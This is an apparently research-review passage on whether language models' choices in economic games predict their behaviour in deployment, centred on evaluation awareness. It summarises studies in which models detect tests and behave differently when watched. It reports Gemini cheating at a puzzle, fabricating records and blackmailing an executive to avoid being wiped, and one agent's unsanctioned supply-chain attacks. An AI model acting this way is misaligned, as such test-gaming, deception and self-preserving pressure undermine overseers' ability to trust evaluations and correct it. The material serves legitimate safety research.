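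Suppose that every model would give $20 out of $100 before post-training. Let G be the amount that post-training adds in all situations, and F the amount that it adds only when a prompt looks like a game. Then

giving in the game = 20 + G + F

giving in deployment = 20 + G

If F is zero for every model, the game correctly predicts how much each model gives in deployment and how the models rank. If F is the same nonzero amount for every model, the predicted amounts are wrong but the ranking is still right. If F differs between models, the ranking can be wrong too. For example, a model with a G of 20 and an F of 0 gives $40 in both settings, while a model with a G of 5 and an F of 30 gives $55 in the game and $25 in deployment. The second model looks more generous in the game but gives less in deployment.

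How far F spoils the ranking depends on how much it varies. If G and F vary independently across models, then

correlation between game and deployment = √(variance of G / (variance of G + variance of F))

When F and G have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71. When F has three times the variance of G, it is 0.5. Averaging over many wordings of the game won't remove F, because F is part of the answer to every wording.

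Retraining should also have different effects in the two cases. Suppose a developer adds a round of reasoning training and the model's dictator giving falls from $50 to $30. If the change is general, the model should also concede less when it negotiates by email, provided its instructions and role stay the same. If the change is tied to the format, its concessions should stay about the same. Liu and colleagues, like Li and Shirado, measured only games, so their results give the combined effect of G and F but not the size of either.

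A new version of a model can change both quantities, so it needs a new measurement. A correction for one version would suit the next only if F had stayed the same, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Affonso found that cooperation moved in opposite directions across successive models from OpenAI and Google.

The same applies to customised versions. Buchanan and Foster trained one attitude to risk into a model in 0.89 hours and the other into the same underlying model in 2.49 hours. A company that spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model on its own sales records could unintentionally change how the model bargains. The developer's published game scores would then no longer describe the company's version.

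## Can a model tell that a game is a test?

Leading models can often tell a test from real use when asked. Apparently no study has measured how often they recognize a standard economic game as a test, but they probably could in most cases, because the usual prompt contains several signs that no customer or colleague wrote it. There is much less evidence on whether a model considers that it might be in a test before it divides the money.

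### Four things that researchers call awareness

When a researcher gives a model a dictator game, the model's activations may contain information that distinguishes the prompt from an ordinary request. The model may answer correctly if asked whether it is being tested, or remark in its reasoning, without being asked, that the question looks like an experiment. It may also give away a different amount than it would in real use.

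Researchers have used the term "evaluation awareness" for all of these, but each can occur without the others. A model may identify a test and still divide the money as it would in real use. A model may also give more whenever a prompt contains a payoff table because training rewarded that, even if it has no internal distinction between tests and real use. A game score is misleading only if the model behaves differently in the test, so evidence that a model can detect tests does not show that its score is misleading.

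### How well models identify tests when asked

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources were tests. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

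Li and colleagues built a new version with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 labelled as real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. They used four questions from Needham's study and 16 new ones, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. For each of 12 models, they picked the set of up to five questions that worked best on a sample of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test".

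AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and stronger models have appeared since. This improvement complicates comparisons between generations, because a newer model might cooperate less in games than its predecessor because it is better at detecting tests.

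The answers depended a good deal on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 where a set of software tasks came from, it almost always said a benchmark, but when they asked about the motivation behind the same tasks, it almost always said the aim was to get practical work done. Models also interpreted the same cue differently. One spreadsheet task included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces review work too.

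### Do models detect the test or the format?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 smaller models with public weights. On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the models identified tests better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the 0.819 the paper cites for people. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance.

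Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Turning on reasoning made almost no difference. Many of the game results in earlier sections come from small open models like these, and test detection is less likely to explain their choices than a frontier model's.

Even this moderate success was partly an effect of format. Tests usually have numbered options and formal wording, so a model can do well by recognising those features. Nayan and colleagues therefore used 5,733 prompts that separate format from purpose, including some tests written as casual messages and some real requests written like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing, because it labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

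*EvalDetectBench* has no comparable control, so format may also explain some of the frontier models' success. A model that relies on format would take a dictator game for a test if it were written as a list of rules, but for a real request if the same choice came in a chatty message. It would also mistake a real customer's request for a test if the customer wrote like an experimenter.

### Information that models hold but rarely mention

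A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts published by Hua and colleagues in 2025. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

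The probes distinguished real users' messages from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Several layers in some models did worse than chance. MASK questions also differ from users' messages in topic and format, so the probes may have detected those differences too.

The models' own outputs rarely showed awareness of being tested. Each model answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and GPT-5.4 graded the outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs scored 0. Most of the rest showed only weak or ambiguous signs, and no model clearly expressed awareness in more than 0.2 per cent of its outputs.

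Heidari and colleagues also checked whether models made such remarks more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model. This is weaker evidence that the scores and remarks are unrelated than it seems, because remarks were so rare. Even if the probe had ranked every output with a remark above every output without one, the correlation would have been only about 0.4 in the model with the most remarks and 0.07 in the one with the fewest. All 1,000 questions also came from the same test, so there was less difference between prompts for the probe to detect.

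Nayan and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can have information that its answers don't reflect. They asked 36 models to judge whether they were under a developer's oversight, and a neutral rewording of the questions made 13 of the models significantly less accurate. On several sets of rewordings, a probe trained on the original questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, including for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent on one set. The distinction between oversight and no oversight was therefore still present in the activations when the model answered wrongly. To find out whether a model uses such information when it makes a choice, researchers would need to change the activations.

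They then compared six measures of awareness across models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. A model's success at classifying transcripts did not predict how well a probe could read the distinction inside it. With about 35 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.33 to be significant, so weaker correlations could have gone undetected. But if all six measured the same ability reasonably well, more than one pair should have been significantly correlated. So a researcher can't use a model's score on one of these measures as a substitute for its score on another.

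### What developers have reported

Developers describe a new model's test results in a system card. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of voiced awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of Apollo's runs, while models that do not reason before answering mentioned it in less than 1 per cent.

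Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, describe a more drastic case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (whether its goals and conduct match what its developer intends). The model had said so often that it was aware of being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

A high rate of such remarks is a good reason to doubt a test, but a model may also notice a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is not a good reason to trust one. The rates also vary so much between models and tests that we can't assume they apply to games. Some alignment tests use elaborate stories that may look contrived, such as one in which the model can blackmail an employee. A dictator game has no such story, but it has other cues that it is a test.

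### What gives an economic game away

The examples in the table come from a prisoner's dilemma in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a trust game in *BehaviorBench* (2026), and dictator games in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*.

| Test cue | Example | How common in real work? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the game | "You are playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 10 rounds" | Rare |
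| Mention of an experiment | The model has "been selected to participate in an economic experiment" | Rare |
| Complete payoffs | 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects | Rare |
| Partner without an identity | "You are paired with another player" | Rare |
| Assigned role | "You are a Banker" | Common, since companies also assign roles |
| Fixed answer format | A single integer and no other text | Common when software reads the answer |

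A cue is evidence of a test only if it appears more often in tests than in real use. Companies often need answers that a program can read, so a demand for a single integer is weaker evidence than a person might think. A complete list of payoffs is probably stronger evidence, because a buyer rarely knows exactly what each outcome is worth to the seller.

Removing one sign that a game is a test can also add another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* includes a second version of its prisoner's dilemma that leaves out the name of the game. This version relabels the options as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit the other person for personal gain" but keeps the same payoffs. A model might not recognise the dilemma but could easily suspect a test of its morals.

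Recognising a game is different from detecting a test. A model could identify the ultimatum game but take it for a student's homework question. It could also classify a prompt as a possible test without identifying the game.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often models recognize canonical dictator, ultimatum or prisoner's dilemma prompts as tests, so any claim about these prompts is an inference from other tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, three frontier models gave scores averaging above 0.83 to a group of benchmarks, and a canonical game resembles the shorter benchmark questions. But a game about sharing may be harder to recognize as a test, because it has no correct answer to grade and real students and researchers send such games to chatbots. It is reasonable to infer that frontier models can recognize these games as tests, but the evidence doesn't show how often they do, and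 the inference is weak for small models.

The closest measurement is in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026). In its simulation, a model must earn credits to pay for its own computing, and it chooses between packages of work that also determine what another model receives. For example, one package pays the model 1 credit and the other model nothing, while a second pays the model nothing and the other model 100. The choice resembles a dictator game, except that the model faces shutdown if its balance falls below zero.

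Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each of three models for any mention of an evaluation, a simulation or an artificial scenario. They used three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Basic version | Choices made public | Model told that it is in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of its 400 responses across all three versions.

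Even when the prompt stated outright that this was an evaluation (last column), GLM 5.3 didn't mention it in more than half of its responses, and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't in about 70 per cent. A response that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't detected one, so the 19 and 4 per cent in the basic version are minimum figures, as Perrault and Wilder also conclude. They could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries for the other two models, which may explain part of the difference between the models. Each percentage is based on only about 130 responses, so the rise from 19 to 27 per cent could be due to chance.

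### Models also suspect tests in real use

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that a model can suspect a test even in deployment. They had six models judge real coding sessions, with about 50 sessions for each pairing of the model that did the work and the model that judged it. The average score was about 0.5, which means the judges called real work a test about half the time. Scores were similar whether the session came from the judge's own family of models (0.498) or another family (0.521).

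Frontier models can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gave every test a 0.9 probability of being a test and every real session a 0.6 probability, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though it rated every real session as more likely than not to be a test.

Some of these false alarms came from the style of the replies. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. In the full collection, some apparent false alarms may be correct, because the transcripts labelled as real use include 20 from a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour from a model, which is a kind of test.

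False alarms change how far a game score should differ from deployment. Suppose that a model gives a dollars when it suspects a test and b dollars when it does not, and that everything else is the same in both settings. Then

giving in the game − giving in deployment = (suspicion rate in the game − suspicion rate in deployment) × (a − b)

Suppose a hypothetical model gives $50 when it suspects a test and $30 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of games and 50 per cent of real tasks, it gives an average of $48 in the game and $40 in deployment. That $8 gap is much smaller than the $20 effect of suspicion. A researcher who removed all suspicion from the game would measure $30, which is further from $40 than the original $48 was. The game would best predict the average amount given in deployment if it raised suspicion as often as real tasks do.

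The true rate of suspicion in deployment is probably below 50 per cent, because the judges in *EvalDetectBench* were asked directly whether they were looking at a test. At a rate of 5 per cent, the same model would give $31 in deployment, and the gap would be $17. The rate probably also varies between tasks, since a one-line request to split $100 between two people looks more like a test than the fortieth email in a negotiation does.

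### Asking can create the suspicion

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models on a story in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Four models never complied. To find out whether these four had recognised a test, he ran the story again with an added sentence asking them whether they were in an evaluation or in deployment.

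Claude Sonnet 4 answered all ten times that it was in an evaluation, while GPT-5.2 gave that answer seven times and was unsure the other three. But in the transcripts, models treated the added sentence as a sign of a test, so Rivasseau concluded that the answers were not evidence of what the models had assumed in the original version. Adding the same sentence to a dictator game would cause the same problem and might also change the amount given.

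Asking a model whether a finished transcript was a test cannot change the original choice, but the question itself can make the model more suspicious. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if the question raises the scores of tests and real sessions equally. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the question affects some transcripts more than others, for instance by raising the scores of ambiguous real sessions but not those of clear tests.

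A result from Nayan and colleagues suggests that such uneven effects are common. They added a statement about being tested to the system prompt and had 35 models classify transcripts again. AUROC fell for 21 models and rose for 14, so the statement must have changed the order of the scores. Although they used a statement, a question that mentions evaluation could have a similar effect.

A study of games could at least include a comparison that Rivasseau lacked, by asking the same question about canonical games and about real requests to divide money. If a model called 90 per cent of the games tests but also 80 per cent of the real requests, most of the 90 per cent would result from asking the question or from a general readiness to suspect a test. Even a large difference would show only that the model can tell the two apart when asked. It might still have divided the $100 without considering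 who was watching.

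## Does suspicion of a test make a model more generous or less?

Suspicion could make a model more or less generous, depending on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test, as researchers usually assume. But Google's Gemini behaved worse when it thought a test was a puzzle or a piece of fiction. If economic games work the same way, suspicion could increase giving under one wording and reduce it under another.

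### The usual assumption

The assumption is based on post-training, which rewards answers that graders approve of. A model that detects a grader should therefore give the approved answer, which in a dictator game would probably mean sharing. Tests would then always overstate a model's generosity, so its generosity in the game would be the most anyone could expect from it in deployment.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weight models in the comparison also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect an evaluation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites similar evidence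 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus. Claude misbehaved less often when it mentioned being tested, and more often when steering made such remarks rarer.

The robot results don't establish that suspicion made the models safer. A blatant hazard probably looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse, so suspicion and safe behaviour could occur together without one causing the other. *SayDo* concludes that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model recognised the test but misjudged its purpose. It reasoned that the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation might be to refuse a hazardous pour, then added, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

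### When Gemini took a test for a puzzle

In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind studied this kind of mistake by running Gemini 3.1 Pro in three publicly available environments. The team uses "frame awareness" to mean any recognition that a situation is not quite what it appears to be. The term covers both evaluation awareness and the belief that a user wants to play out a story.

| Environment | Task | A way to misbehave | Runs |
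|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | 40 workplace tasks, such as completing patient records before an audit | Invent the missing data | 400 |
| Secret Number | Find a number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses, when 30 per cent of the "higher" and "lower" hints are wrong | Open the file that contains the number | 60 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Handle email for a company whose technology chief is about to wipe the model | Blackmail him over an affair | 100 |

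With so many wrong hints, an honest player of Secret Number will usually fail. The prompt included a request not to cheat, and in half of the runs it also allowed the model to give up and submit −1. This option reduced Gemini's cheating somewhat, but Gemini still often looked at the answer or found another way around the puzzle.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored the conduct in each run from 0 (ethical) to 2 (clearly unethical). It also read the tested Gemini model's full reasoning and scored frame awareness from 0 (the model engages with the scenario as presented) to 5 (the model treats it as entirely unreal). A score of 1 meant ambiguous signs, and the team counted 2 or more as clear awareness. Remarks such as "in a real situation I would" counted as signs of awareness, but ordinary mentions of the prompt, such as "the prompt says", did not. The team adjusted these instructions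 until their own reading confirmed that runs scoring 2 or more were unambiguous. Results were similar when GPT-5.4 judged a sample instead.

Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the runs with clear awareness as it did overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to misbehave in the same environments, so the misconduct was avoidable. The team then had the judge record what Gemini thought the situation was, and found opposite patterns that were not visible in the average.

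| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules | Fewer |
| A test of its safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

Most of the clear cases involved a safety test or a puzzle, so there is less evidence about traps and simulations.

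Gemini often called an environment a "CTF" (capture the flag), a security exercise in which players win by breaking into a system. In the blackmail scenario, it reasoned that the affair, the tight deadline and the unreachable chief executive were a classic puzzle setup, and that blackmail was the solution. The team point out that if the scenario had been a puzzle, the behaviour would have been easier to defend, since people do things in games and plays that would be wrong elsewhere.

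Recognising an ethics test did not always prevent misconduct. In one ODCV-Bench run, Gemini wrote that it was facing "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle". The team describe such reasoning as mixed or confused and think it needs further study.

### Did the reading cause the behaviour?

The team acknowledge that they found only a correlation, since they did not test whether changing what Gemini thought the situation was would change its behaviour. They doubt that Gemini mentioned puzzles as an excuse, because most such tests grade what a model does and not the reasons it gives. They also report similar behaviour in Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer.

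The correlation could look stronger than it is because the recorded reading partly depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When Gemini considered several readings, the judge had to record the one Gemini "effectively acted on". If Gemini suspected both a safety test and a puzzle, and then committed blackmail, the judge would therefore tend to record a puzzle.

Differences between the environments could also contribute to this link. The Secret Number prompt states that the problem measures algorithmic reasoning and that the model will be graded, so a model that calls it a test of ability is right. If cheating is also especially tempting there, pooling the environments would link seeing a task as a puzzle with misconduct, even if that interpretation didn't affect the model's behavior.

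On the other hand, the judge had to assess Gemini's conduct in light of any plausible interpretation Gemini had of its task. This should have made the puzzle runs look more ethical, but they still looked worse. On balance, the study is good evidence that suspicion doesn't reliably improve Gemini's behaviour, and weaker evidence that a particular interpretation of the task causes a particular action.

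If suspicion of a test can worsen a model's behaviour as well as improve it, the rate of misconduct in deployment could be higher or lower than in the test. The test rate is commonly read as a minimum for deployment, but that holds only if suspicion never worsens behaviour. Google DeepMind's team therefore warn that these tests often give neither a minimum nor a maximum for misconduct in deployment. Developers still can't dismiss the misconduct as harmless play, because a model that readily treats a test as a puzzle may do the same with a real task that resembles one.

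*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) draws the same distinction for models in simulated computer networks. A test could overstate misconduct if the model believes the environment is simulated, but understate it if the model believes it is in an alignment test. Most of the models tested considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often treated the services as real in one part of a run and as simulated in another, so assigning a single belief to each run may be too simple.

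*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often questioned whether its environment was real and correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. This suspicion may have contributed to its unsanctioned actions, but the researchers call the effect an open question. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), directly changing models' test awareness had effects that varied by model.

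### What the readings would mean for an economic game

None of these environments was an economic game, so the following predictions are inferences. A model that thinks a dictator game is a test of fairness has a reason to split the money equally. If it thinks the game is an exercise in game theory, the expected answer is the equilibrium, which is to give nothing. If it thinks it is in a simulation without consequences, it may play to win and keep everything. This last prediction is the least certain, because the model could instead imitate a typical participant, who gives away about 30 per cent.

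*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) gives some indirect support for the link between reading a game in moral terms and cooperating. It tested several wordings of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and found that moralised instructions increased cooperation compared with the canonical ones. The experiment did not measure suspicion, so a model may simply have taken the moral language as a request to cooperate.

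The game may affect which reading a model adopts. The dictator game has no opponent to outguess, so it looks more like a question about fairness, while the prisoner's dilemma looks more like a puzzle. This might be why DeepSeek-V3 was generous in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost always defected in their prisoner's dilemma. The games' different payoffs could also explain this, even if the model suspected nothing.

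An invented example shows why a model's interpretation of the game matters. Suppose a model with $100 to divide gives $50 when it treats the game as a fairness test, nothing when it treats it as a strategy puzzle, and $30 when it treats the choice as real. A researcher tries two wordings of the game.

| Reading | Amount given | Share of runs, first wording | Share of runs, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
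| Fairness test | $50 | 60% | 10% |
| Strategy puzzle | $0 | 10% | 60% |
| Real choice | $30 | 30% | 30% |
| **Average given** | | **$39** | **$14** |

The model gives an average of 0.6 × $50 + 0.1 × $0 + 0.3 × $30 = $39 under the first wording and 0.1 × $50 + 0.6 × $0 + 0.3 × $30 = $14 under the second. It suspects some kind of test in 70 per cent of runs under both wordings. If it takes every choice in deployment as real, it will give $30, so the first wording overstates its generosity by $9 and the second understates it by $16.

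More generally, if f is the share of runs in which this model sees a fairness test and p is the share in which it sees a puzzle, then

average in the game − amount in deployment = f × (50 − 30) + p × (0 − 30) = 20f − 30p

The error is positive when f is more than one and a half times p, and negative when it is less. Most studies of evaluation awareness measure how often a model suspects a test, which is therefore not enough to correct its score. The researcher also needs to know what kind of test the model suspects and how much it gives under each reading.

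The two errors can also cancel out, so an average that matches deployment is weak evidence that the model took the game as real. If the model saw a fairness test in 42 per cent of runs and a puzzle in 28 per cent, its average would be $30, the same as in deployment, even though it suspected a test in 70 per cent of runs. The problem would be visible in the individual answers, most of which would be $50 or nothing.

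The same problem affects predictions about which model is more generous. Suppose the two columns describe two models given the same wording, and both would give $30 in deployment. One would score $39 and the other $14, so a company comparing them would think one was more generous even though they behave identically in real use.

### Telling a model that it is being watched

Researchers can test the effect of observation by telling some models that someone is watching and others that nobody is. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, did this with GPT-5.2, but they measured its style rather than its choices. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of the model debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. The system prompt described one of five situations, with 20 sessions for each.

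The main measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which indicates how varied the vocabulary is. The table shows how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last.

| What the system prompt told the models | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
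| They are under observation, with no university named | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI system is monitoring them | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

The first and fourth rows, which directly compare watched and unwatched models, did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. Vocabulary differed significantly only between the first and last rows. Messages for an audience were clearly longer than those in every other condition, but only by about 3 per cent.

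Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that when four of the conditions were repeated, the averages differed by at most half a percentage point. With 20 sessions per condition and this much variation between sessions, independent runs should typically differ by about two points. The close match is therefore a reason to check whether the runs were independent, and shouldn't count as extra evidence for the effect.

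The researchers suggest that a model may behave differently because it is being audited. When they read the debates, they found that watched and unwatched models argued for the same positions at a similar level but organised their arguments differently. A model that writes in numbered lists when watched may still divide $100 the same way.

### Observation inside the games

Other experiments have measured how models' choices in a game change when they are told those choices will be observed. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In about half of 1,000 trials, the models were told that future opponents would see their choice. In the rest, they were told that it was anonymous and unrecorded. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models and by 3.9 points in the two instruction-tuned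 ones, though the smaller increase may be due to chance.

The models shifted in the same direction as people, who gave more in Hoffman and colleagues' dictator game when the experimenter could see their choices. But the public version of the models' game also promised one reputation point for cooperating and took one away for defecting. The models may have been responding to that incentive, or to the hint that cooperating was the right thing to do, rather than to being observed.

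In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied what players could see in a ten-round public goods game. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played in groups of ten, and each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every player. Players saw either only the group's average contribution (the anonymous version) or what each player had contributed (the public version). In the anonymous version, contributions as a share of players' wealth fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Making contributions public cancelled that decline.

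This comparison does not isolate the effect of being watched either, because players in the public version also learned more about the others. A model that saw one player contribute everything might have followed that example even if nobody could see its own contribution.

Some groups included one or two programmed players who always contributed everything. GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it expected the others to give, but it gave more when contributions were public and the group had two of these players. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and think the model was seeking approval. They say this is confirmed by its immediate return to self-interest once the scrutiny ended.

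Their own results contradict that claim. After the tenth round, each model played one more game with nine strangers and no record of past contributions. GPT-4.1 generally contributed very little, but more if it had played in one of the public groups with two programmed players. It kept only its own summary of its beliefs from the earlier game, so it may have still expected people to cooperate. Approval-seeking could still explain its behaviour in the first ten rounds, but the final game does not confirm it.

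In both experiments, the observers were other players, who could respond to a bad reputation in later rounds or games. A researcher who records a model's answers is not a player and cannot respond in this way. The results therefore suggest how a model might behave when its business partners can see its choices, such as in a marketplace with public ratings. They are less direct evidence of whether a model gives more because it suspects a test.

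### Telling a model that the money is real

Researchers also tell models that a game is real, often because they copy the instructions from a human experiment. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) told models that their points would become tickets in a $30 lottery, although the lottery had no consequences for them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) told models that their neighbours in the game were human.

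When every model is told that the stakes are real, the results can't show whether that claim changed the models' behavior. The rest of the prompt may also undermine the claim. An ultimatum prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) states that the tokens "have real monetary value", but it also describes the task as an economic experiment and names the game.

A comparison of real and imaginary money would have to keep the amounts the same. When Huynh and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, cooperation changed by up to 64 percentage points in Grok, and it often rose in some of the five models they tested while falling in others. If a prompt about real money also used larger sums, nobody could tell which change had affected the answers.

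A researcher could test the usual assumption more directly by giving a model the same dictator game with different statements about its purpose. One version would describe the game as a test of fairness, another as a test of strategic reasoning, and a third would give no purpose. If suspicion of any test makes a model more generous, the model should give more in both of the first two versions than in the third. If the effect depends on what the model thinks is being tested, it should give more in the fairness version and less in the strategic reasoning version.

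## Do game results match what models do in fuller tasks and in trade?

Game scores give some information about how models perform in longer tasks, but there is little evidence that they predict fairness or generosity in those tasks. In one comparison of 41 models, choices in economic games were related to how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports, but the more cooperative models often wrote worse reports. Studies of how models describe themselves, and studies that present the same dilemma through many different stories, give further reasons for doubt. None of these studies had models buy or sell anything, so applying their results to trade is an inference. In trade, a client's instructions may also matter more than the model's own disposition.

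### The same models in games and in scientific teams

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights in six economic games, then on scientific work in teams. The models came from twelve families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, and each game ran 50 times.

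| Game | What each player chooses | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10 | A player earns twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus their own effort |
| Shared resource | How many tokens to take, up to 10, from a pool of 100 | What is left triples, and the ten players share it equally |
| Shared resource with fines | The same, then whether to fine members of their own group | A fine costs the payer 1 and the target 2 |
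| Collective risk | How much to contribute in each of ten rounds | If the total stays below 100, everyone may lose all their savings |
| Team production | How many units to draw, up to 10, for their own work | Each unit costs the player 1, and everyone earns 20 if both teams produce enough |
| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between themselves, their group and everyone | Tokens for the group double, and tokens for everyone grow by half |

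In the shared resource game, for example, a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. Each extra token a player takes earns them 1 but reduces their share of the remainder by 0.3, so a selfish player takes ten. If everyone does that, each player ends with 10, compared with 30 if nobody takes any. The study leaves out the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, so it can't show whether generosity towards a stranger carries over to other work.

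In the second half of the study, each model staffed four teams that in turn prepared a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The agents could run code and send messages, and a team could ask an earlier one to redo its work. The data, on subjects such as animal populations and faulty sensors, were synthetic, so the researchers knew the correct findings. All four teams paid for the text they read and wrote from one shared budget of between $0.50 and $10, so the writers might not finish if the earlier teams spent too much.

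Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each report for accuracy, quality (features such as statistical tests and references to other teams' work) and completeness (how many of the seven expected sections had real content). Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each game score was related to these outcomes among models of the same size with the same results on three standard benchmarks. The table shows the estimated change, in points out of 100, when one of a model's game scores is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

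| Higher score in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in weakest link | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| More contributed in collective risk | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| More drawn in team production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| More taken from the shared resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| More taken when players could fine each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| More given to the group in public goods | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

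Only the +4.3 could be due to chance, according to the researchers' own test. They conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable property of models, separate from general ability, and propose using the games to screen models quickly. All six games together take about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific run.

The signs of the estimates in the table make this hard to accept as it stands. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game, the most familiar measure of cooperation here, wrote less accurate and less complete reports. On these estimates, a company that used this game to choose models would do worse on two of the three outcomes.

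The two largest figures, +65.1 and −52.0, come from two versions of almost the same game. A model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other, and a regression can then give the two scores large effects in opposite directions that mostly cancel. When a model takes one standard deviation more in both versions, quality rises by 13.1 points and completeness by 35.4, while accuracy falls by 4.5.

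### What might explain the link?

Kumar and colleagues expected cooperation to matter because the teams shared a budget. But the size of the budget had no clear effect on any of the three outcomes, even though the largest was twenty times the smallest. Hiding the budget from the agents made no clear difference either. If more money didn't improve the reports, leaving more of it for the next team probably didn't improve them much, so something other than restraint must explain most of the link.

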